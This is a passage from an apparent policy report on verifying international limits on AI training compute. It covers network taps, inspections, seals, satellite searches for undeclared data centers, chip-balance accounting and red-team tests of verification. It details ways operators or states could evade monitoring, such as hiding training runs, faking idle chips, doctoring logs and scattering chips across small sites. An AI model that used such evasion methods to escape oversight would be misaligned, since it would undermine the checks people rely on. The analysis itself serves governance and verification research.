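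Filling the memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the built-in disks would take hours. The verifier needs to fill the disks too, because an operator could otherwise save the hidden run there, pass the check and resume. Overwriting both erases the run's progress, unless the operator has already moved a copy past the taps to somewhere outside the checked group of servers.

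The verifier can choose idle chips at random too. If the operator declares 30,000 chips idle and 10,000 of them are secretly training, eight random checks have a 96% chance of reaching at least one of the 10,000. But the checks have to begin without warning, or the operator could move the run to chips the verifier did not choose. They also interrupt honest customers' work when an idle server has to return to service, which gives operators a reason to ask for fewer checks.

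### A test that could settle the question

Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one server that runs a model, one gateway and one verification server. This could show whether the parts work together, but not whether a determined operator could cheat undetected. In their draft, a red team would test that by playing the attacker and trying to run undeclared work on monitored chips at a significant scale and get the results out.

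To support a certificate, the test would need a working data hall with paying customers and some truthfully declared training. In a hall with 1,000 chips, a hidden run of 10^23 FLOP would use a tenth of a month's capacity, the same share as a run of 10^25 FLOP on the Malaysian campus. The red team would control the site as a real operator does and choose its own methods, including labelling work falsely, faking idle time and splitting a run with a second site. It should also have a copy of the monitoring equipment to practise on, because a state would test its methods in secret before using them. The verifiers would not know whether or when a hidden run took place, and periods without one would show the rate of false alarms.

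The sampling formula also gives the length such a test would need. If the verifiers caught 29 hidden runs out of 29, we could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of runs like these. If they missed one, they would need 46 runs for the same confidence. At one run a month, 29 runs would occupy a single hall for more than two years, so the test would need several halls or shorter runs. A second red team should play a dishonest verifier and try to steal the operator's secrets, since no state will accept a system that catches violations but leaks its models. The test should also measure cost. The target in Cankaya's draft is less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

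The organisers would have to set the acceptable numbers of misses and false alarms before they began, or each side could interpret the outcome as it liked. A mixed result is quite possible. The checks might detect hidden work in halls that only serve customers but fail to confirm the size of a declared training run. States could then certify sites that only serve customers, and the Malaysian campus would have to give up training or go without a certificate.

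## What inspectors can establish, and what they would learn

A network tap copies only the traffic that passes through it, so someone has to make sure no second cable leaves the hall. Someone also has to check that the building and chips match the operator's description. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and six include challenge inspections, short-notice visits to places where another state suspects a violation. No state has yet carried out such inspections at another's data centers, so the procedure has to come from these proposals and older arms control treaties.

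### From the drawings to the return visit

Suppose inspectors visit the Malaysian campus, which has 100,000 chips, and begin by checking the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear plants against their drawings, including during construction, so that nobody can add a hidden room or pipe. Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers. The inspectors would measure the halls and compare the transformers and cooling equipment with the declared number of chips. A hidden hall with 10,000 chips would need about 14 megawatts of power and enough cooling to remove the heat. If everything matches, the campus probably has no large second cluster on the day of the visit. The inspectors can't rule out later construction, and if the campus was built before the agreement, they won't have seen what was installed behind the walls.

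Next, the inspectors count the chips. The campus has 12,500 servers with eight chips each, but the inspectors do not have to open them all. Scher and Thiergart propose checking that a random sample of the registered chips is present. If the operator has moved 1,000 chips elsewhere, a sample of 299 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the sampling formula given earlier. Unregistered chips are harder to find because they are not on the list, so the inspectors have to look into every rack. They also have to examine some chips for tampering, since an operator can move a label from one chip to another.

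Even a perfect chip count does not show what the chips were used for. Under a missile treaty, having too many missiles is itself the violation, so inspectors can largely stop after counting. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, accuses both the US and Chinese governments of applying this "count-and-cap" logic to AI, which it describes as a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons. This is a good objection to an agreement that only counts chips, but in most of the proposals the count is a first step that establishes how many chip-hours the operator has to explain.

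Tracing the cables gives inspectors a better idea of what a hall can do. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while a chatbot can run on a few. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group might have 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside link that can carry text but not the updates that training requires. One such group would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors find that all the chips are in such groups, the hall is very unlikely to be training a model above the limit with its present wiring.

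However, the wiring may have been different a week earlier, and technicians can change it after the team leaves. Better methods for training over slow links would also weaken this check. The check does not help with a campus that declares large training runs, because that campus needs the fast links. Inspectors there can only confirm that every cable leaving the hall passes through a tap.

Power records cover the weeks before the visit. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If the meters recorded 145, the operator would have to explain the difference, which could be due to hidden chips or to air conditioning in hot weather. The comparison is difficult when a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary computers. Power records can also test claims about idle chips. If 10,000 chips were idle, they should have used much less electricity than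 the rest. But Baker and colleagues consider such readings too coarse to verify what the chips were doing.

To establish how a site has used its chips, inspectors need records of the work itself. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues think that visits could probably detect forbidden training runs only if the chips kept activity logs. They also expect violators to hide hardware and doctor the logs. Inspectors could interview staff as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors that right, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. An engineer might contradict a false log, but probably not if the government is listening to the interview.

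Before they leave, the inspectors install cameras and seals. A seal is a numbered fastening that nobody can open and close again without leaving a trace. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world. With one seal on each server, the Malaysian campus alone would need 12,500. If 1% of the servers needed repair each month, technicians would open 125 seals, and somebody would have to watch each repair or review the footage. Intact seals and uninterrupted footage are good evidence that nobody replaced a chip or moved a cable, but an operator can start a forbidden run from another building without touching the hardware.

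The last step is for inspectors to return unannounced. Unannounced visits work well against physical changes, because an operator needs time to remove 1,000 extra servers or rewire a hall. They work less well against software changes, because an operator who hears that inspectors are at the airport can save a checkpoint and switch the chips to customer requests within minutes. Inspectors could also miss a run by chance. If the operator carries out one 2.9-day run a month, a visit on a random day has only about a 10% chance of falling within it. Twelve monthly visits would have about a 70% chance of coinciding with at least one run, but the inspectors would still have to recognise it.

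Inspectors can be most confident about chips that are switched off. Scher and Thiergart give the example of chips stacked on a table instead of installed in server racks. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this in the worst case, where the operator can cut power to the whole facility from a single point if monitoring leaves too much doubt. This makes inspection a dependable way to enforce a shutdown, but an operator that has shut down its campus doesn't need a certificate.

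### A missile factory and a chemical plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate to make sure none carried the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use the case in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* to introduce an analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

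Guarding the gate made sense because a missile is large and has to leave the factory before an army can use it. The inspectors did not need to watch the Soviets design or assemble anything. Inspectors at the gate of the Malaysian campus could likewise make sure that no chips left. But a training run can take place without anything passing through the gate, and the finished model leaves through an optical fibre.

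New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, did without resident inspectors, reportedly because they had cost a lot and achieved little (Mauricio Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023). Inspectors under New START, the INF Treaty and START I mainly counted and measured things at declared sites, and the treaties limited them to between 10 and 28 visits a year. Neither side is widely thought to have attempted the most serious violation, keeping far more strategic weapons than the treaties allowed, so the good record is little evidence of how inspections would cope with a determined violator. The United States did accuse Russia of secretly testing a banned missile, but that was 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, long after the resident inspectors had left Votkinsk.

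Chemical plants are more like data centers. Most belong to private companies, have trade secrets and make legal products with equipment that could also make forbidden ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors on a visit tour the plant, agree on a plan, examine the equipment and then review the records. Visits are longer and more thorough at plants with more dangerous chemicals. An AI agreement could similarly require short visits to sites that only run models for customers and much longer ones to training sites.

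The convention also allows managed access, so the host can limit what inspectors see. In a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

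Much of this would work at the Malaysian campus. The operator could cover a customer's name on a rack or let the team choose five halls at random. Logging off the computers, however, would defeat the purpose of the visit, which is to find out what the computers were doing. A restricted chemical test has a counterpart in the sealed evaluation described earlier, where trusted machines examine the operator's records and release only a short verdict.

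Any member of the convention can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to invoke such rights when a great power backs the violator. They propose that certain anomalies in compute data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would remove one political obstacle, but it requires instruments that produce few false alarms. States would also have to accept inspections they could not stop, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto.

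### How many inspectors it would take

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, 95% of the mechanisms relied on inspectors whom the parties sent to each other, and 4.9% used inspectors from an international institution. In treaties with many members, 47.4% used inspectors from an international institution. This is some precedent for an international inspectorate for AI. The researchers consider it strong precedent, but slightly more than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties worked another way.

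International institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The researchers therefore want most verification to come from continuous monitoring, with inspectors following up anomalies and making routine visits to the largest sites. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly two per facility. At that rate, inspectors would have to rely on cameras, taps and logs to verify almost all of a site's work.

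The number of inspectors needed depends on how many sites there are and how often inspectors have to be present. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. If these were all in campuses of 100,000 chips, there would be about 200 sites. The estimates below use the $80,000–130,000 a year that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for IAEA and OPCW inspectors. The estimates for monthly visits are based on teams of six that stay five days, with each inspector spending 100 days a year at sites. The estimates for permanent posts are based on each inspector working 1,700 hours a year.

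| Arrangement | Inspectors per site | Inspectors for 200 sites | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits | 3.6 | 720 | $58–94 million |
| Two inspectors on duty at all times | About 10 | About 2,100 | $165–270 million |
| A resident team as large as Votkinsk's | 30 | 6,000 | $480–780 million |

Even monthly visits would take about seven times as many inspectors as the OPCW has. These figures leave out travel, managers and laboratory staff. They also understate the number of sites, because many chips are in smaller data centers. If the average site had 10,000 chips, there would be about 2,000 sites, and monthly visits by teams of only three would take about 3,600 inspectors.

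Recruiting suitable inspectors would probably be a bigger obstacle than funding them. Thirty inspectors would earn at most $3.9 million a year, less than 0.1% of the price of a $5 billion campus. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior machine learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate needs some people with that expertise to judge whether a training record is plausible, though not to count chips or check seals.

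The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, which the researchers blame for a loss of expertise. With the same limit, an inspectorate of 720 would have to replace more than 100 people a year. Some of them would presumably join AI companies and bring knowledge of what they had seen at competitors' sites. The chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months, so methods for inspecting AI sites would need frequent revision.

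### More assurance, more exposure

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

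Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks an AI agreement could stall in the same way. His example is a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and allow each other to monitor it. To confirm the size of a run, an inspector may ask how many chips took part, how they were connected, how busy they were and what data passed between them. A rival would also learn from the answers how quickly the country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

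The host therefore restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access and makes the host more afraid of espionage. According to Daley, each improvement in verification can make the next problem worse.

He also doesn't expect better technology to solve this. Software that can find a hidden training run in a site's data can also show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. A rival could work out a company's schedule by combining even brief compliance reports with satellite images, job advertisements and records of chip shipments. The host also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data it hands over today.

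In the test-ban debate, critics pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents of the ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a violator. Opponents of a compute limit could exploit real uncertainties in the same way, because somebody will always be able to describe a way to split up a training run that inspectors cannot completely rule out.

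Managed access and sealed evaluation are the best available answers to Daley, though they protect some secrets better than others. Inspectors do not need to see a model's weights or training data. A sealed evaluation could show that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP without revealing its actual size. For checks that require human judgement, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the information auditors receive, or physically isolating auditors who volunteer for the job. AI auditors might eventually replace human ones, since an operator could have the AI's memory wiped afterwards, but it is unclear when they would be reliable enough.

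A site's capacity is much harder to protect. To check that no chip-hours are missing, the verifier has to know how many chips the campus has and how fast they are. Those figures also show how quickly the host could train a new model in a crisis. The verifier needs this sensitive information as evidence of compliance, so a filter can't remove it. States may accept this for commercial campuses, whose size rivals can already estimate from satellite images and sales records. They have much more to lose by disclosing the capacity of a military site.

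The history of arms control is more encouraging than the 1963 example alone suggests. The Soviet Union feared espionage and rejected inspections when it negotiated the first strategic weapons agreements, completed in 1972. By the end of the 1980s, it allowed American inspectors to live beside one of its missile factories. A government can therefore come to accept much more exposure, although inspectors can more easily avoid learning secrets when watching a factory gate than when checking a training run.

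Daley thinks agreement is possible. He wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", which would let the inspected side check what a system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not in a full system under attack by a state. Daley also recommends that the two sides test methods together before their negotiating positions harden. A group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

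There are small signs of interest in such work. Researchers from China and Western countries have studied the problem together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could allow the two countries to cooperate on more cross-border risks. Earlier in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two governments would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Even their mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working then.

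### Whether registering chips is mass surveillance

Other critics worry more about their own governments than about foreign spies. When the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several people called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Their concern is understandable, because a government that knows where every AI chip is and can enter every data center might later use those powers for something else. The American ban on cocaine is a warning, since it led to no-knock raids and street searches that affected many people uninvolved in the trade.

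Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that chip registration would be more like the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories that make these medicines and pharmacies that buy them register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacists also enter each sale to a patient in a database that doctors across the state can consult. These rules have not created a police state, and a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. Alexander, a doctor, admits that they produce a lot of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because there are fewer chip factories and they belong to larger companies.

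Plan A would not require a licence for a laptop or phone. Alexander puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, far more than an ordinary computer costs, and reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. He concedes that if production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them or require chips that cannot train AI. The plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander considers this a real loss of freedom, though not surveillance.

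His comparison works well for Plan A's large companies. In one respect it understates his case, because a chip register would contain nothing like a patient's prescriptions. The comparison works less well for Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, whose much lower threshold would also bring university departments and small firms onto the register.

It also does not settle what happens to customers' data at the sites. Plan A calls for consumer AI services to keep none of their users' data, whereas the network taps described earlier are useful only if the operator stores the traffic for later checks. If the Malaysian operator keeps a customer's conversation so that the verifier can test it, the police could demand it too. Storing conversations for only a few weeks would reduce the privacy risk, but the verifier would have to choose its samples within that time.

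## Whether undeclared sites can be found

The taps, seals and memory checks at the Malaysian campus would not reveal a second campus that Malaysia had never declared. Nuclear inspection had the same gap for decades, and states began to close it only after inspectors discovered Iraq's undeclared nuclear program.

### From listed plants to whole countries

In the 1960s the IAEA inspected particular items, under rules published as INFCIRC/66. A country that bought a reactor from abroad usually had to accept inspections of that reactor and its fuel, but it could build a second one nearby without inspection, as long as the second used nothing from the first.

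The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, required more of states without nuclear weapons. Under a model agreement called INFCIRC/153, such a state accepts checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These checks formally covered the whole country, but in practice the state declared its material and inspectors visited the declared sites to check that none was missing.

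Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers, and inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had also been building a large, undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

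Ordinary inspections had not uncovered any of this. A defector described the programme in 1991, and inspectors then photographed lorries taking enrichment equipment away from a site while guards fired warning shots. Iraq had also chosen an enrichment method from the 1940s that most specialists considered obsolete, so hardly anyone was looking for it. The earlier findings about the declared fuel were largely correct, but they were poor evidence of what else Iraq was doing.

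The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to accept. Those that do must declare uranium mines, factories for enrichment equipment, related research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice or less and take swabs, which pick up microscopic particles of enriched uranium. AI training leaves no such residue, and the nearest equivalent is heat, which many industrial buildings also give off.

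The IAEA words its yearly conclusions according to how much access it had:

| Agreement | What the state opens to checks | Conclusion if the IAEA finds no problem | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/66 | Listed facilities, equipment and material | The listed items stayed in peaceful use | A certificate for one campus |
| INFCIRC/153 | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | The declared material stayed in peaceful use | Certificates for every declared campus |
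| INFCIRC/153 with the Additional Protocol | The same, with wider declarations and access | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | Certificates for declared campuses and a search for others |

The IAEA needs years of evaluation before it will conclude that all nuclear material in a country, undeclared as well as declared, remains in peaceful use. In the early 2020s, it had drawn this conclusion for a little over seventy states.

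Checks at a declared site can sometimes point to an undeclared one. In 1992 North Korea told inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two waste sites missing from its declaration. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them. Inspectors at a data center might likewise find a model in use that no declared training run could have produced. This works only if the violator brings the hidden model to a declared site, and a government that wanted the model for its army would not need to bring it there.

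### India's listed facilities

India never joined the NPT, and after it tested a nuclear device in 1974 it could buy little nuclear fuel or technology abroad. In 2006, as part of a deal with the United States, it agreed to divide its nuclear industry in two. It would open 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, to IAEA inspectors and keep inspectors out of the other eight. India chose which reactors to open, and a 2009 agreement with the IAEA lists the facilities open to inspection.

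The arrangement helps countries that sell uranium to India, because inspectors can confirm that the fuel stays in the listed reactors. It gives almost no information about India's weapons. Critics of the deal also pointed out that imported fuel for the civilian reactors frees India's own uranium for military use, even if every inspection goes perfectly.

Chips are interchangeable in much the same way. Suppose the Texas operator sends 100,000 new chips to a certified campus in Malaysia and moves its commercial customers there. The certificate is accurate, but the operator has freed up 100,000 chips elsewhere. A partial certificate would therefore be useful to a chip supplier who wants to know where its own products went, but much less useful to a rival state that worries about the total number of chips.

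India's arrangement has one advantage over Iraq's, because other governments know that it leaves out eight reactors and can estimate what those produce. A state that refused to open its military data centers could at least declare that they exist and how many chips they hold, so that its rivals could plan for the gap.

### What satellites can see

A large data center is easy to photograph, and two case studies by the Federation of American Scientists show how much a trained analyst can learn from the images. In April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that parts of the site had no foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August.

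The second case was xAI's Colossus campus in Memphis. Counting its cooling units gave an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that range corresponds to about 140,000 to 360,000 chips. An aerial photograph showed 35 gas turbines at the site when xAI had been offered permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

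In both cases the analyst already knew where to look. The federation considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations are unknown, since small ones can sit inside existing buildings and even very large ones may look too generic to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic and expect satellites to reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. They rely on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

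The two views conflict less than they seem to, because recognising a data center in an image is a different task from searching a country for one. A search also produces false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 50,000 large buildings, inspectors would have 500 buildings to rule out. The images are affordable. Prices start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering Malaysia's 330,000 square kilometres would cost about $5 million, though clouds would obscure part of it and sharper images cost many times more.

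The 10-megawatt limit comes from the cooling equipment:

- **10,000 chips.** The site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building itself can be as small as 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so the combination stands out.
- **1,000 chips.** Air-cooled chillers are enough, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same ones.
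- **100 chips.** Everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

These differences apply to sites that the owner has not tried to hide. A government could put 10,000 chips inside a working factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that nobody can fully rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they expect the larger size to be difficult to hide.

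Thermal images may help, because a building full of chips has to release its heat. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres apart. The federation lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research, so how well it would work is unknown. It would probably be most useful for checking whether a supposedly empty hall is warm. It would be hard to tell a data center from a bakery or a foundry from thermal images alone.

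Public researchers have measured how much AI compute they can find. In late 2025, the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's survey held about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, the survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*.

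Epoch AI's survey nearly tripled its coverage in under a year, but it still leaves out more than half of the world's AI compute, and its database consists mostly of American sites, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. According to the same document, researchers learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times, and found Amazon and Microsoft buildings in Ohio while looking for one that belonged to Meta.

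Neither figure is a detection rate for hidden sites. Much of the missing 56% is probably in ordinary commercial data centers that the researchers have not yet covered, and the 44% includes many sites that their owners announced in press releases. A government could use its legal powers to cover far more than 44% and still miss a deliberately concealed site.

### Power, money and people

Utilities could look for hidden data centers by their electricity use, which barely changes between day and night. However, cryptocurrency mines and some factories use power in the same steady way. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 megawatts, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, while the United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. The search would not work for sites of 100 kilowatts, because millions of medium-sized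 commercial customers use about that much.

Scher and Thiergart add that an operator may not need a new building. Many existing data centers have enough power for AI chips, so an operator could replace ordinary servers with AI chips without changing the roof or the grid connection. This helps explain why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips through the supply chain.

Sales records can already be used to identify the owners of most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would reduce the unexplained number to around a million. However, knowing who owns the chips does not reveal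 where they are, and the owner can resell them.

Smuggling shows how much the records can miss. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, many of them in cases that no court has yet decided.

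American authorities hid location trackers in the packaging of selected servers, and sometimes inside the servers, to follow individual shipments, according to a Reuters report described by Crouse (2025) in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. Trackers can expose a smuggling route, but they only cover shipments that somebody already suspected.

Payment records could also help reveal undeclared sites. At $30,000 each, 15,000 H100s cost $450 million, excluding the building, and sums of that size usually pass through banks. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence, which seems a strange omission. Financial intelligence would not be enough on its own, though. One Chinese reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of restricted chips in about three months of 2025, and the public learned of the sales from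 the Financial Times.

Finally, staff may reveal a hidden site. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a site with 50 staff has about a 39% chance of exposure that year, and one with 200 has about 87%. If the government uses a small, loyal group of the kind Baker and colleagues warn about, say 50 closely watched people, each person's chance of reporting might be 0.1%, and the site would have only about a 5% chance of exposure.

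Most of these methods work much better against a company than against a government. If a Malaysian company has hidden a site, Malaysia's government can search its customs data, protect an engineer who comes forward and order the power company to hand over customer records. But if the government itself has hidden the site, its own officials control that evidence, and foreign verifiers are left with satellites, their own intelligence agencies and whatever the chip suppliers know.

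### A balance of chips

The suppliers' records allow a different approach, which starts from how many chips a country ought to have. A verifier adds up everything that came in, subtracts everything that went out, and compares the result with what inspectors have found:

**unlocated chips = starting stock + production + imports − exports − retired chips − located chips**

Suppose a country had 600,000 AI chips when the agreement began. It has since imported 500,000, exported 60,000 and retired 40,000, and it makes none of its own. It should have one million. If inspectors have located 985,000, or 98.5%, then 15,000 are missing.

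The AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of chips under Plan A, though Astral Codex Ten gives this figure once as a share of all existing chips and once as a share of China's. The forecast is for a search with the full cooperation of chip companies, so it is not directly comparable with the 44% that public researchers have found.

Chips are in one way much easier to account for than nuclear material, because they come in whole numbers and can carry serial numbers. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. If every factory registered every chip it made from now on, new chips could in principle be accounted for exactly.

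The main uncertainty is about chips that have already been sold. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) notes that chip companies often do not publish exact sales, so Epoch AI has to work from financial reports and analysts' estimates. A 5% error in a total of one million is 50,000 chips, more than three times the 15,000 missing in the example. The smuggling estimate for China is uncertain by more than a million. A verifier who started today with public figures could not tell whether 15,000 Chinese chips were missing.

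An agreement could reduce this uncertainty by giving owners a reason to come forward. Epoch AI points out that selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so many of the chips are presumably in ordinary data centers whose owners have little to fear from their own government. These owners might register if the United States promised not to punish them.

A country could cheat most easily on the chips it subtracts from its total as retired or exported. If 15,000 of the 40,000 chips reported as retired are still running in secret, the count of missing chips will be 15,000 too low. Inspectors would have to see retired chips destroyed, or at least collect them. For exports, the importing country would have to confirm that chips with the same serial numbers arrived.

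Chip counts for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, show a real discrepancy. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, many of which are in Malaysia. These counts don't show where the other 50,000 or so chips were. They might have gone to China, or they might have been in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

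A balance would be easier to maintain if few countries could import chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, which would bar states without certified regulation of frontier AI from importing advanced chips. Exporters would then have an official list of permitted destinations. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that once the agreement covers all new production, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the start. Hidden chips would also wear out and be hard to replace.

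### What the missing chips could do

A site with 15,000 of the chips assumed earlier, each doing 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s, performs 6×10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1.9×10^26 FLOP a year. It would reach the example limit of 10^25 FLOP in 19 days. So even if inspectors located 98.5% of a country's chips, the rest could break the limit almost nineteen times a year.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that all 15,000 chips are in one place with fast connections. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a site would need about 21 megawatts, which is usually large enough to identify in satellite images. The owner could instead divide the chips among three 7-megawatt sites. Each would probably be too small to identify this way, but could still reach 10^25 FLOP by itself in 58 days.

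Scattering the chips more widely would slow training much more. Suppose they are hidden in offices and containers in 150 groups of 100. One group working alone would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. To finish sooner, the groups would have to train one model together over ordinary internet links, which are much slower than the networks inside a campus. If training methods improve until scattered chips work half as efficiently as those at a single site, all 15,000 together would finish in about 39 days, and the slowdown would no longer be much of an obstacle.

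Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's case for Plan A, say about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare. The other 1% of 20.2 million chips would be about 200,000. These presumably belong to thousands of universities and companies, and a government would have to collect them before they were much use for a large training run. Consumer chips are an even worse substitute. According to Astral Codex Ten, limits on memory and communication make each small chip far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

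How much computing the missing chips could do also depends on their age. Epoch AI counts 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as 126 H100-equivalents. If the 15,000 missing chips were all A100s, they could perform about 6×10^25 FLOP in a year and would need two months to reach 10^25. They would also use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI counts Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, mostly Nvidia's newer B200s, as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 15,000 chips could perform around 4×10^26 FLOP in a year. The balance should therefore measure chips by performance, since a state that hides only its best chips could hide more than 3% of its compute with 1.5% of its chips.

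How much undetected compute is tolerable depends on the agreement's purpose. Plan A aims to keep a secret project from overtaking the open ones, and it calculates that a state using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a self-accelerating burst of AI progress. For that purpose, a few illegal training runs of 10^25 FLOP might not matter much. Enforcing an agreement that treats every such run as dangerous would require finding nearly all of the 15,000 chips within weeks.

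### How good the search has to be

The limit on training largely determines how hard the search is. A lower limit lets a violator work with a smaller site:

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Power | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 800 | 1.1 megawatts | Poor, since it resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 8,000 | 11 megawatts | Uncertain, close to the smallest size that satellites can recognise |
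| 10^27 FLOP | About 79,000 | 111 megawatts | Much better, though concealment is still possible |

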